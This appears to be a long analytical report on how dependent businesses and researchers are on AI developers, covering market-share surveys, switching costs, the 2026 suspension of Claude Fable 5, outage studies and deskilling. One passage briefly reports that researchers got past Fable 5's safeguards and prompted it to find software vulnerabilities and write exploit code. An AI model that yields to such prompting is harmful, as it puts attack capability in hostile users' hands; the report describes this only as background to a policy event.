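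A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat comes closer to measuring dependence. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports on the August survey, which covered platforms for building agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's platform at all, 69 per cent had made it their main one, compared with 38 per cent of the 45 that used Anthropic's. A company that has built its agents on one developer's platform will usually find it harder to leave than one that only pays for access.

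The ranking of the three companies changes with what each source counts:

| Source | Producer's business | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, Nov 2025 | Invests in Anthropic | US business spending on models | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, Jan 2026 | Invests in OpenAI | Spending by 100 large companies | – | 56% | – |
| Ramp, in The Decoder, April 2026 | Sells expense software | Ramp customers that pay the developer anything | 34% | 32% | – |
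| Marshall, August 2026 | Publishes technology news | Main platform for agents, 162 companies | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| Menlo Ventures, Nov 2026 | Invests in Anthropic | Business spending on models | 55% | 31% | 9% |

The size of the market is just as uncertain. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four estimates for 2025, ranging from Menlo's $37 billion to $1.478 trillion from the research firm Gartner, which counted all AI spending worldwide. Menlo's total includes $12.5 billion spent on access to models, and the three companies' 88 per cent share of that is $11 billion. This is 30 per cent of Menlo's whole market but less than 1 per cent of Gartner's.

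### Falling shares and departing customers

OpenAI's share of the business market, measured by use rather than spending, fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures, 2025). If customers were locked in, one might expect the early leader to have kept more of its share.

But in Farrell and Shapiro's theory a seller can lose share while its old customers stay locked in, and something similar may have happened to Google. Menlo estimates that business spending on using AI grew 5.4 times in the year to September 2026, while Google's share of model spending fell from 21 to 9 per cent. If model spending grew as fast as the total, Google's sales rose to 2.3 times their earlier level:

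5.4 × 9 ÷ 21 = 2.3

Once growth slows, changes in market share will be better evidence of customers leaving a provider. Growth may be slowing among Ramp's customers, whose AI spending rose only 1.65 per cent in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

The same caution applies to Ramp's figures for the summer of 2026, when OpenAI regained ground on Anthropic. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) treats them as a sign that firms switch easily as performance, prices and data rules change. Ramp's index alone can't show that, because a company that starts paying OpenAI while still paying Anthropic raises OpenAI's figure without having switched.

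### Consumers, owners and chips

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, writes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that OpenAI has the most consumer subscribers. He notes that a subscriber's past conversations, and the personal settings built on them, are hard to move to another service. Some of these subscribers also use ChatGPT for work. Tully and colleagues cite an estimate that work accounts for 27 per cent of use on the paid Plus plan. The estimate comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Aaron Chatterji, then OpenAI's chief economist, and others. When employees pay with their own cards, their employers may rely on OpenAI without having a record of it.

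The leading developers also share owners. Taboga notes that Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft in OpenAI, and Alphabet, which owns Google, in Anthropic. Alphabet therefore owns the third-largest supplier in Menlo's latest figures, Google, and part of the largest, Anthropic. Counting Anthropic and Google as one supplier would raise the index from about 4,100 to about 5,100, but this would overstate concentration because a minority investor does not control a company. Still, a customer who moves from Claude to Gemini has not moved to a fully independent supplier.

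The chip supply is even more concentrated. Taboga calls Nvidia the primary supplier of the processors that run AI models. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. This shows that the spread of cheaper models from new developers did not reduce what the industry as a whole pays Nvidia, though revenue does not measure Nvidia's share of the world's computing power. A shortage of computing power can also keep customers from using a good alternative. Days after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had more demand than it could serve and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

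### Companies with several suppliers

Many large companies already use models from more than one developer. Wang and colleagues found that the share of large companies in their sample testing or using three or more model families rose from 68 to 81 per cent in less than a year. Paying more than one developer is less common among Ramp's customers, who include many smaller firms, but it is increasing. Kharazian (2026) found that 16 per cent of them paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. If that share was still the same in April, nearly half of each developer's paying customers on Ramp also paid the other.

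How much protection this offers depends on what the company uses each model for. Kharazian suggests two explanations for the overlap. Engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, in which case the company will keep paying for both. Or companies may be trying Anthropic before settling on one supplier, in which case the overlap will shrink. Wang and colleagues' respondents favoured OpenAI for general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic for software development and data analysis. To count two such suppliers as substitutes, a researcher would need to know whether the company has tested each one on the other's tasks.

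Some customers use an intermediary that does this testing for them. The coding tool Cursor, for example, works with models from several developers, and Tully and colleagues credit part of its success to letting programmers use new models as soon as they come out. Its users can change models without changing tools, though they now depend on Cursor. Such arrangements matter because companies increasingly buy AI products instead of building them in-house. In 2025, 76 per cent of the uses that Tully and colleagues recorded were bought, up from 53 per cent in 2024. With bought products, the vendor often decides how hard it is to change models, as Epic does in Groningen.

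Wang and colleagues believe that switching costs are rising. Their evidence is that many OpenAI customers still run older models, often because they adopted them early and the models work well enough. That could be a sign of lock-in, but customers may also stay with an older model because they are satisfied with it. An investor in OpenAI has reason to hope that customers will stay with the company, and the survey doesn't directly measure the cost of switching.

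### The price of staying

Klemperer's theory predicts that locked-in customers will pay a premium to stay. The best place to look for that premium is OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one account. Menlo Ventures has invested in OpenRouter too.

Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025, which the MIT Sloan School of Management described in January 2026. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open-weight models, yet the open-weight models reached about 90 per cent of their performance. By the study's estimate, moving work to open-weight models could save around $25 billion a year worldwide.

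Taboga concludes that users were paying for reliability, for integration with other tools and to avoid switching models. The last explanation is the weakest for this market, because a developer on OpenRouter can often change models by changing a name in a request. Prompts and tests may still need work, but OpenRouter's users are among the least locked-in customers, and they still paid the premium, probably because they thought the closed models were better.

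A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price when an AI agent has a long task. Suppose that a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. An invented closed model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and an open-weight one 98 per cent. Their chances of finishing are:

Closed: 0.99⁵⁰ = 61 per cent

Open-weight: 0.98⁵⁰ = 36 per cent

Now suppose that an attempt costs $5 with the closed model and $1 with the open-weight one, and that each failure wastes $20 of somebody's time. Including failures, one finished task costs about $21 with the closed model and $38 with the open-weight one. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) similarly argues that price per token is a very poor guide to the cost of a task because repeated attempts and failures matter more. PitchBook lists July 2026 prices from $4.25 to $50 per million output tokens, with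 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the most expensive. Anthropic ranked first in spending in Menlo's figures for the same year, which means that many business customers were not choosing the cheapest model.

Some customers move when the saving is large enough. Taboga mentions the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Across OpenRouter, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 64 per cent of traffic in January 2025 and 62 per cent a year later, but only 23 per cent by late July 2026.

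Most of that fall in share came from new work going to other models rather than existing work leaving the four companies. Between January and July 2026, weekly use of the four companies' closed models rose from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, while use of all other models rose from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. Agents probably account for much of this growth, since Menlo estimates that they now generate 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens.

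Menlo estimates that the models it calls open-source, most of which are open-weight, account for 19 per cent of business use but only 4 per cent of spending. If both figures cover the same customers, closed models cost between five and six times as much per unit of use.

According to Databricks, open-weight models' share of business tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July 2026 to 30.9 per cent in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). Databricks hosts AI models for business customers, so it gains when they run open-weight ones on its platform. Blake also reports that a business AI user at the 99th percentile spends 281 times as much as the median user. With use that uneven, a few very large customers could have quadrupled the share while most companies changed nothing.

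### How good the alternative is

By mid-2026, the best open-weight models were close to the best closed ones on general tests. Taboga compares them on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. In June, the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, was about five points behind the leading closed model. In July, Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced as an open-weight model, scored 57 and came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher than Kimi K3. Closed models have improved since, so these scores describe only the gap that summer.

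Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight alternative, offered limited savings. Running the whole index with it cost about $2,400, against $3,400 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,600 with Fable 5, and it produced text at less than half the speed of either. GLM-5.2 was much faster and cost only about $700, so a company could save more by switching to it, but it was a weaker model.

Few customers could run Kimi K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about 31 times as many as the Llama model that the hospital in Magdeburg runs on a single chip. At one byte per weight, holding it in memory would take about 20 of the Nvidia chips that Dong and colleagues used for their audit. Most customers would have to rent it from a company with enough hardware. If several companies offered it, customers could choose among them, but unlike the hospital, they would still depend on an outside company to run the model.

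Dong and colleagues found signs of this barrier among universities. They used a Gini index to measure how unevenly the use of each type of model was spread across institutions. The index is zero when every institution has an equal share and close to one when a single institution has nearly all the use. In 2026 it was 0.90 for open-weight models with more than 70 billion weights, compared with 0.82 to 0.83 for closed models and small open-weight ones. A poorly funded laboratory may therefore find a closed model easier to get than an open-weight model of similar strength. Among the open-weight models of known size in the papers, half had 8 billion weights or fewer.

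A company that could afford the hardware to run a model itself might still want to stay with its provider. Taboga observes that customers usually buy a service that includes search, security, technical support and somebody to hold liable when things go wrong, none of which comes with model weights alone. Banks and public bodies may need such guarantees before they can use a model at all. Companies have also connected coding agents to their own systems, set access permissions and built tests around one model's behaviour, and they would have to redo this work if they switched.

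Share prices roughly indicate whether investors expected customers to switch developers. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in January 2025 after DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model, because investors thought AI might need fewer chips. After Kimi K3 came out, Nvidia fell 4.6 per cent, while two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell most, by 35 and 17 per cent. Contracts that track Anthropic's value fell 1.8 per cent, and those that track OpenAI's fell 5 per cent. Taboga infers that investors expected the big American developers to keep their customers despite a strong new rival.

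That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. As Taboga acknowledges, companies were reporting earnings during both episodes, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The Anthropic and OpenAI contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders can move the price. Even a perfect measure of investors' expectations would not distinguish trapped customers from satisfied ones.

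### Use that leaves no trace

The hospital in Magdeburg runs Llama on its own server, so it would be missing from nearly all of these business records. Commercial data therefore tend to understate the use of open-weight models, and they omit the customers who have done the most to reduce their dependence on AI developers.

The records also contain little information about clouds. A company can access the same model through its developer, a cloud provider or a service such as OpenRouter. Dong and colleagues found that no major conference or journal checklist includes a question about which route authors used, and they warn that some resellers deliver a different model from the one they advertise. Without this information, nobody can calculate how many of the field's experiments would stop if Azure stopped operating. The business surveys also omit the route when they count models by brand.

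All of these records describe choices people made while their usual model was still available. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, and customers had to manage without them whether or not they had planned to leave.

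## What happened when access was lost

Market records show what customers chose, but people who choose a tool differ from people who don't. A keen programmer may adopt a new model early, and she may finish more work than her colleagues even without it. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, points out that a sudden loss of access avoids much of this problem because it affects everyone at once, whatever their skill, motivation or workload. Users must then turn to the best substitute, and researchers can measure the loss that remains.

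Other things may change in the same weeks, so researchers compare the people who lost access with similar people who didn't. Suppose programmers finish 90 per cent of their tasks on time before losing a model and 84 per cent afterwards. Over the same weeks, programmers who never used that model fall from 88 to 86 per cent, perhaps because of a public holiday.

Change with the loss: 84 − 90 = −6 points

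Change without it: 86 − 88 = −2 points

Estimated effect of the loss: −6 − (−2) = −4 points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups and of events that affect both equally. It assumes that both groups' results would have changed by the same amount if access had not been lost. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups' results changed by similar amounts at other times.

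### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order three days later, at 5.21 pm that Friday, to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff.

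The order was a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls involved. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, whatever that person's country or purpose. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

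The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the researchers prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile users could do the same. Anthropic replied that weaker models, its own and other companies', could find the same vulnerabilities.

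Customers had little reason to expect the order. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, was not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its legal powers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, add that the government had published no criteria for acting and that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts. Any continuity plans companies had were for suppliers that fail, but this supplier was working normally and had no power to restore the service. In Lovett's terms, the government's power over these customers was close to arbitrary, because there was no known rule for when it might be used.

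Some users first had to work out why they had lost access. The blogger theahura (2026) writes in *Tech Things* that he was building a computer game one evening when his coding agent reported that its model no longer existed. He suspected his login, then a usage limit, and then a fault in software his own team had written. He had started to inspect that software when a friend told him about the order. This is only one anecdote, but Woodward and Rogoyski also report that businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task.

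All Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which had been its best general model until three days earlier. Rival developers' existing models were also unaffected, but access to their newest ones was less certain. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. A customer who wanted to replace Fable 5 with the latest American rival would therefore have faced another restriction from the same government.

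On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, by Bove's count. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

When Fable 5 came back, a stricter filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique, but it also caught more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic let most subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to pay for it separately. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that subscribers complained about both changes, and that Anthropic later extended their access through 12 July.

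### How 297 developers got on without it

The suspension gave researchers a rare chance to see how much a frontier model contributes to real work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed programmers on GitHub, a website where people develop software together. Programmers there propose changes to a project as "pull requests", which become part of the project when somebody merges them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it.

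Hua found 297 developers who named Fable 5 in at least one pull request during its first three days. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

The Fable users switched models almost at once. Before the suspension, 82.3 per cent of their pull requests that credited a Claude model credited Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9 per cent credited Fable 5 and 74.6 per cent credited Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was noticeably weaker on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, where it had scored 69.2 per cent, compared with 80.0 per cent for Fable 5.

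Hua estimated the effect by averaging merge rates over the two periods with Fable 5 and subtracting the rate during the suspension, after adjusting for each developer's usual rate and for same-day changes in the comparison group. Using both the loss and the return of access makes a coincidence less likely, because any other cause would have had to affect only the Fable users, begin around 12 June and end around 1 July.

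With access to Fable 5, the merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.4 to +4.3. The model may therefore have made no difference, or may have added up to about four merged pull requests per hundred.

The unadjusted figures show why the return matters so much to the estimate:

| Period in 2026 | Claude-credited pull requests naming Fable 5 | All pull requests merged within 7 days |
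|---|---|---|
| Before release, 26 May to 9 June | – | 92.7% |
| Available, 9 to 12 June | 82.3% | 94.6% |
| Suspended, 15 to 30 June | 0.9% | 91.8% |
| Restored, 2 to 15 July | 26.9% | 90.5% |

The merge rate fell by nearly three points between the middle two rows, but it fell again after Fable 5 came back, so the suspension may not have caused the first drop. The same developers also opened about as many pull requests without Fable 5: 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua had no reliable comparison group for that count, so it is weaker evidence than the merge rate.

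Hua's explanation is that programmers mostly give coding agents tasks that older models can already do. Results from five ordinary upgrades between April and September 2026 fit this explanation. Each new model scored between 5 and 18 points higher than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, yet the merge rate of the 1,208 developers who switched changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). If Hua is right, these programmers could do without the newest model because their tasks did not require it, and losing access would affect them more once they began giving agents harder work.

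### What the merge rate misses

The developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short to build up much of the switching cost that Klemperer describes. Most were going back to a model they had used the previous week. A company that had spent a year adapting its prompts and tests to Fable 5 could have had a much harder time.

Hua also excluded pull requests from the first weekend, from the evening of 12 June until 15 June, because they might contain code written before the switch. This makes sense for comparing two models, but it leaves out the hours when agents stopped mid-task and people like theahura were looking for the fault. The estimate therefore measures vulnerability (the loss after users have adjusted) much better than sensitivity (the loss before they have adjusted).

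Merge rates above 90 per cent leave little room for improvement. During the suspension, about 8 in every 100 pull requests were still unmerged after a week. Hua's interval is wide enough that Fable 5 could have got about half of these merged in time, which some teams would consider well worth having, or could have slightly reduced the number merged.

A merge is also weak evidence of quality when people approve their own work. Hua examined 2,019 of the pull requests and found that developers had merged 95 per cent of them themselves. 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else, and the typical one was merged within half an hour. If a developer had accepted slightly worse code from Opus 4.8, or spent an extra hour correcting it, that would not have shown up in the merge rate. It is somewhat reassuring that developers reversed only 0.3 per cent of merged pull requests within 30 days, whichever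 of the two models had helped.

Only about 1 per cent of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, so Hua repeated the analysis on every pull request from the same developers, whether or not it named a model, and found a difference of 0.5 points. When each developer counted equally, so that a few prolific ones could not dominate, the difference rose to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.1. Hua ran many versions of this analysis, and only this one gave a statistically significant result. Still, it suggests that the typical developer may have lost a little more than the average across pull requests indicates.

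The 26.9 per cent figure for July looks like a verdict on Fable 5, as if most users had found that they didn't need it. But Anthropic was rationing the model, its filter was sending some programming requests to Opus 4.8, and a new and cheaper alternative, Claude Sonnet 5, had come out on 30 June. A quirk in the records also lowers the figure. Another 33.7 per cent of the July pull requests credited Claude without naming a model, and most of those came from one developer who used a customised credit line. Among the rest, Fable 5's share was about 41 per cent:

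26.9 ÷ (100 − 33.7) = 0.41

Even that is half its share in the first three days, when novelty probably raised it.

Fable's best substitute, Opus 4.8, was also made by Anthropic, and users could switch to it in the same tool, under the same account, and keep most of their instructions. The suspension therefore tested their dependence on one model much more than their dependence on Anthropic. Some may also have tried a rival's agent, but Hua could not see which tool had written most of their code. To learn what customers would lose without Anthropic, a researcher would need to observe all its models becoming unavailable at once.

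### When a whole service goes down

Outages come closer to that test, because they can disable several of a developer's models at once. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a registry of outages at 30 AI and infrastructure companies from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu started with 8,189 reports, mainly from the companies' own status pages, but many described the same event. Moonshot, for example, opened 35 hourly tickets during a single outage on 10 July 2026. After merging duplicates, Wu had 5,868 incidents.

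Of these, 709 were disruptions at AI model developers that affected programmers and lasted between an hour and a day. Anthropic had 303, totalling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totalling 887 hours. At least one of the 17 model developers in the registry had a qualifying disruption in about one hour out of seven. The companies gave a cause in about one status report in twenty. Among these disruptions, the most common stated cause was a problem at a cloud company the developer relied on, which accounted for 27 per cent of those with a cause given.

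Wu studied how outages affect work by looking at traders on Ethereum, a blockchain, because their work leaves a public record. A blockchain is a shared ledger on which anyone can run small programs called contracts. Some traders write contracts to make quick profits, for example by buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another in the same instant. The ledger shows when a trader releases a new contract and every trade that existing contracts make.

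Wu followed 8,997 addresses, which are accounts on the ledger, and compared days with and without disruptions at OpenAI or Anthropic. The comparison allowed for the month and the day of the week. After an eight-hour disruption, the number of addresses releasing a new trading program changed as follows:

| Day | Releases relative to a normal day | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
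| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

Releases fell by a third on the day of the outage. Wu attributes the second dip, two days later, to the time it takes to write and test a program. An outage during final tests delays a release due that day, while an outage during writing delays one due two days later. By the third day, traders were catching up, though the interval for that day includes no change. Over the four days, about 15 per cent fewer addresses than usual released a program. That drop is just outside the range of chance under only one of Wu's two methods for calculating uncertainty.

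Eight hours is also a long outage, since the disruptions at OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 3.6 hours. Wu's statistical model assumes that each extra hour reduces releases by the same proportion, about 5 per cent (0.951⁸ = 0.67 over eight hours), so an average disruption would reduce that day's releases by about 17 per cent.

Several checks support a link with AI. The same traders also release contracts that do not trade, and the number of addresses releasing them barely fell, to 0.94 of its normal level. If the traders had taken the day off, or if Ethereum had been slow, both kinds of release should have fallen. The drop for trading contracts was just as large after Wu allowed for simultaneous failures at cloud companies.

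Programs that traders had already released kept running during outages at any of the 17 developers, and trades that exploit price differences ran at 0.99 of their usual rate (interval 0.96 to 1.02). These programs have to decide within milliseconds, but a request to an AI model over the internet takes seconds, so they cannot wait for a model's answer before each trade.

Liquidations did not follow the pattern. In a liquidation, a trader repays part of a loan whose collateral has lost too much value and takes the collateral at a discount. During outages, liquidations fell to about a quarter of their usual number in Wu's main sample and to about half in a larger one. Wu does not explain the drop. Liquidations happen in bursts when prices move, and in some comparisons they were already scarce before the outage began.

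The results on a second network, Base, are less clear. Trading there continued as usual, and 12 per cent fewer operators released trading programs two days after an eight-hour disruption. But the number of programs released per hour was almost the same during outages as at normal times.

The traders in Wu's study reacted more strongly to losing a service for a few hours than the programmers in Hua's did to losing a model for 19 days. The two studies count different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but users' expectations may explain part of the contrast. Fable users did not know when the model would return, and they had a good substitute in the same menu. A trader whose AI service fails at noon can reasonably expect it back by evening, and may prefer to wait. The ledger does not show who used which AI service, or whether someone waited, switched or wrote the code by hand.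 Diaries can show this, and *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) collected them from office workers who had lost access.

### Needing AI to build and needing it to operate

Wu's results show a difference between two ways of depending on an AI service. A trader may need AI only to build her trading program, which then runs without it, or she may need AI to operate the program because it queries a model before each trade. If the AI service fails, work on unfinished programs stops, but finished programs that don't use a model keep running. Programs that query a model stop unless the user has a backup.

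The letter-writing tool in Groningen calls an AI model for every draft, so when the model is down, doctors write the letters themselves. Epic's programmers may also use AI to write the surrounding software. If their coding assistant went down, doctors would not notice, although a promised improvement might arrive late.

Wu found that trading continued, but this should not reassure the hospital, because trading happens too fast for the business to use AI models while it operates. Like the hospital, a company with a customer-service chatbot does use AI models while it operates. So does a company whose AI agents process invoices, although invoices can usually wait a day.

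The Fable 5 suspension affected both kinds of use, but Hua could observe only building. Companies whose own products sent requests to Fable 5 had to do more than choose another model from a menu. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told such companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and automated workflows for anything that called the suspended models. Some might call them under an alias, or because the company had set its software to adopt each new model automatically. A company with that setting could have moved to Fable 5 and lost it within a week without anyone deciding to use it.

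Before sending the work to Opus 4.8, these firms also had to check their promises to customers, their data-handling rules and any tests regulators required. For a bank, those checks might take longer than the 19-day suspension. No study has measured how many firms were in this position or how much the suspension harmed them, so the small effect Hua found on programmers cannot be used to estimate the harm to everyone who used Fable 5.

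A company can find out which kind of dependence it has by listing the tasks that call an AI model every time they run, since those would stop in an outage. For everything else, it needs to know how long its systems can go without changes. Wu points out that traders have to keep rewriting their programs because exchanges and rivals keep changing, so even a program that runs without AI earns less as it ages.

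### Older bans and outages

Earlier studies examined AI systems far weaker than those of 2026, so their estimates are out of date. But the studies cover situations that the newer work does not.

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky, in *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI* (2024), compared GitHub users in Italy with users elsewhere in Europe. According to *Beyond Code*'s summary of their results, losing ChatGPT had no significant effect on the amount or quality of Italian developers' work overall, but less experienced developers did better without it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) takes the latter result as a sign that ChatGPT may have been holding beginners back.

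*Beyond Code* studied the same ban, with developers in France and Portugal as the comparison group. It estimates that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4 per cent, and that beginners were among those who gained. The two careful studies thus disagree about whether beginners were better or worse off. Part of the difficulty is that the ban was short and people could get round it with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. Both research teams also had to judge productivity from public activity on GitHub, as Hua did later.

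Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (2025), found that fewer shares changed hands on the American stock market during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Some investors were apparently using ChatGPT to digest the news before they traded. Unlike Wu's traders, these investors read and decided at human speed, so they needed AI to operate. They did not necessarily lose by trading less, since they may have traded later or avoided a bad decision.

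Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found evidence that some users can outgrow their dependence. *Generative AI at Work* (2025) studied customer support staff whose software suggested replies during chats. Wu reports that staff who had used the software for several months kept their faster pace even when it went down. They had apparently learned what good answers looked like, so the employer lost less from an outage the longer staff had used the software.

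That result may not carry over to other work. Support workers read each suggestion before sending it and see similar problems every week, so they have more chance to learn from the suggestions than a programmer has to learn from an agent's work after handing it a whole task and merging the result half an hour later.

### From hours to months

A short loss of access may make dependence look smaller than it is. People can postpone work for a day with little harm, as Wu's traders seem to have done, but not for a year. They can also keep using what AI has already given them, such as working software or good replies they remember. But software eventually needs repairs, and new products raise questions that no support worker has answered before.

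Rivals may also lack the computing power to serve everyone who leaves. A developer can easily take on a few new customers, but if a company of Anthropic's or OpenAI's size shut down permanently, all its customers would need computing power elsewhere at the same time. Moonshot's experience in July 2026 suggests that a popular alternative can run out within days.

But a short loss of access can also make dependence look larger than it is. Some of the disruption is confusion, which users go through only once. In an outage of a few hours, few people will sign a contract with another developer or set up their own server, although either might solve the problem within weeks. Multiplying the first day's losses by 365 would then greatly overstate the losses from a year without access.

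Which error is larger depends on how a firm uses AI. Suppose two firms each sell £100,000 of services a week, and an AI developer withdraws its model from both. The first firm ran a chatbot on the model, and loses 40 per cent of its sales for two weeks, until its engineers have connected the chatbot to another model. The second firm used the model only to write its software, and has found no other way to do that work. Its software keeps running, but as faults accumulate the firm loses 1 per cent of its sales in the first week, 2 per cent in the second, and so on.

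| Time since the withdrawal | Chatbot firm's total loss | Software firm's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | £40,000 | £1,000 |
| 2 weeks | £80,000 | £3,000 |
| 12 weeks | £80,000 | £78,000 |
| 26 weeks | £80,000 | £351,000 |

The chatbot firm appears 40 times more dependent than the software firm after one week, but after half a year the software firm has lost more than four times as much as the chatbot firm.

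It also matters whether users lose a model or its maker. On 24 July 2026, six weeks after the suspension began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored 79.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with Fable 5's 80.0. If the government had never allowed Fable 5 to return but had left its successors alone, Anthropic's customers would by then have had a model about as good on that test. If they had lost access to Anthropic altogether, they would also have lost Opus 5 and every later Anthropic model, and would have had to rely on other developers for comparable models.

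## How well people work once AI is taken away

If every AI developer withdrew at once, or if some withdrew and the rest had no computing power to spare, people would have to do the work themselves. Users who lose the skill to do so depend more on whoever supplies the AI. Researchers have taken AI away from users to test how well they can still do the work.

The diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* covers ten people in South Korea who went four working days without large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers chose them because, according to a questionnaire, they used such models often and depended on them. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. The participants wrote 200 diary entries, one each time they felt the urge to use a model, and gave interviews afterwards.

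Most participants managed without AI, but worked more slowly or to a lower standard. One student put tasks off until the study was over, and decided that her emails to her professor didn't need perfect English. Another gave up organising information, which she would normally have had a model do. An English teacher was nervous to discover how much longer it took to find materials. Several participants disliked asking other people for help because they expected to be a burden, though two found human help better than help from the models.

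They also benefited from working without AI. They understood their work better when they had to build the argument themselves, and felt that the result was their own. Having less time made four of them think about which skills their profession really required, and one graduate student decided that learning to code wasn't worth the effort.

All ten participants said that language models had held back their skills, but they could be wrong, and nobody graded their work or compared it with the work of people who kept their AI. One student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, so the study did not cover the task she would have found hardest.

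### Lost skill, missing skill, reluctance and habit

People may work badly without AI because they have lost a skill, never learned it, don't want to make the effort, or have got used to working another way. *Deskilling* usually means the first of these. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines it as the decline of an existing skill through lack of use. In principle the remedy is to practise again, but people who never had the skill would need to learn it.

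The junior developer in the diary study called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". He may have forgotten how to find bugs or never have known, and only a test from before he started using AI could show which.

| Problem | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | A developer can no longer find bugs that he once found | Unaided scores before and after months of AI use, compared with people who didn't use AI |
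| Skill never learned | A student has only ever coded with ChatGPT | Unaided scores after learning with AI or without it |
| Reluctance | A student postpones work until AI is back | Which tasks people refuse, and how much pay would change their minds |
| Habit | A student finds it tiresome to choose search terms | Whether performance recovers after days or weeks without AI |

### Learning with AI

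*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that programmers who learned something new with an AI assistant knew less about it afterwards than those who learned without one. Tamkin works for Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

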